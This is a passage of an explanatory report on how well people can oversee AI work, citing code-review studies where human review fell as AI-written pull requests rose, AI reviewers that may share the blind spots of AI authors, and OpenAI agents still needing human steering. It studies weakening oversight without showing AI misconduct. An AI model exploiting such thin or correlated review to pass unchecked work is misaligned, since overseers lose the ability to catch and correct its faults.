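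In such cases people can judge the machine's track record more easily than its advice. They might have it make hundreds of smaller predictions whose outcomes are known within weeks, and see how often it is right. People come to trust weather forecasters this way. But the method works less well if the machine is good at small predictions and bad at large decisions, which is quite possible if its abilities are uneven.

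### What happened to code review

Software companies were among the first to find out what happens when machines produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the changes are added. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

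The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, partly because more people were writing them, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
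|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked at it. As the workload doubled, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before and approved about twice as many changes without comment, as one would expect if they were running out of time.

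Quality did not obviously suffer. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before and later reversed a slightly smaller share. Perhaps the human reviewers had caught little that the automated ones would miss. But He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss many faults, including code that works today but is hard to maintain. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but a slow decline could take years to show up.

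Where people did review AI-written changes closely, those changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to final acceptance, after allowing for their size, and they attracted about 9% more comments. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the number of rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. The paper also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes got no review, and that people often spent their time steering the AI instead of independently reading its code.

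The companies that build AI may have the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this rate stayed nearly the same after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among a group of highly automated contributors called "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

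### How much help agents still get

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents used by the company's researchers were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If checking each agent day took two hours, a researcher would spend more than six hours of an eight-hour day checking.

The agents still got a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks. The intervention figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without help, since a researcher might step in to save time or change the request. It also leaves out the tasks that failed, and an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded.

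This looks more like working with a capable junior colleague than deferring to an adviser. In other respects, agents now give the help that people used to give. OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical support less often than they used to when an experiment goes wrong, and one team has stopped holding regular sessions to help them.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, people would have to judge whole research programmes, which are harder to check than a day's code.

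### When human help adds nothing

Eventually, human help might no longer improve a machine's performance. Genewein and colleagues called this "human obsolescence" and considered it as a stricter test of superintelligence, but set it aside. Chess programs may already have reached this point, but chess is only one task.

The experiments on human–AI teams do not show that any system is close to the point where human help adds nothing. A pair that does worse than the machine alone may be making poor use of what the person knows. The reviewer who lowered the machine's score from 950 to 932 caught 30 of its errors, and a laboratory test would have turned that into a gain. Human help adds nothing only if no arrangement can benefit from it. This would be very hard to establish for a machine that works across many fields, because someone might always find a better arrangement.

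Genewein and colleagues think that people with AI tools might keep contributing long after machines overtake them. Even after that, somebody would still have to put the machines to a use that people find worthwhile.

A health minister might use a machine to predict exactly how many deaths a new cancer drug would prevent, and how much pain the same money would relieve if spent on hospices. The machine might even predict which choice voters would prefer. But if voters would rather decide for themselves, a correct prediction is no substitute for asking them. This gives people a reason to keep such decisions, though a busy minister could still let the machine choose.

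The organisers of world championship chess matches already forbid players to use the chess program Stockfish. It could beat either player, and its help would improve nearly every game, but people want to see what the two players can do without it.
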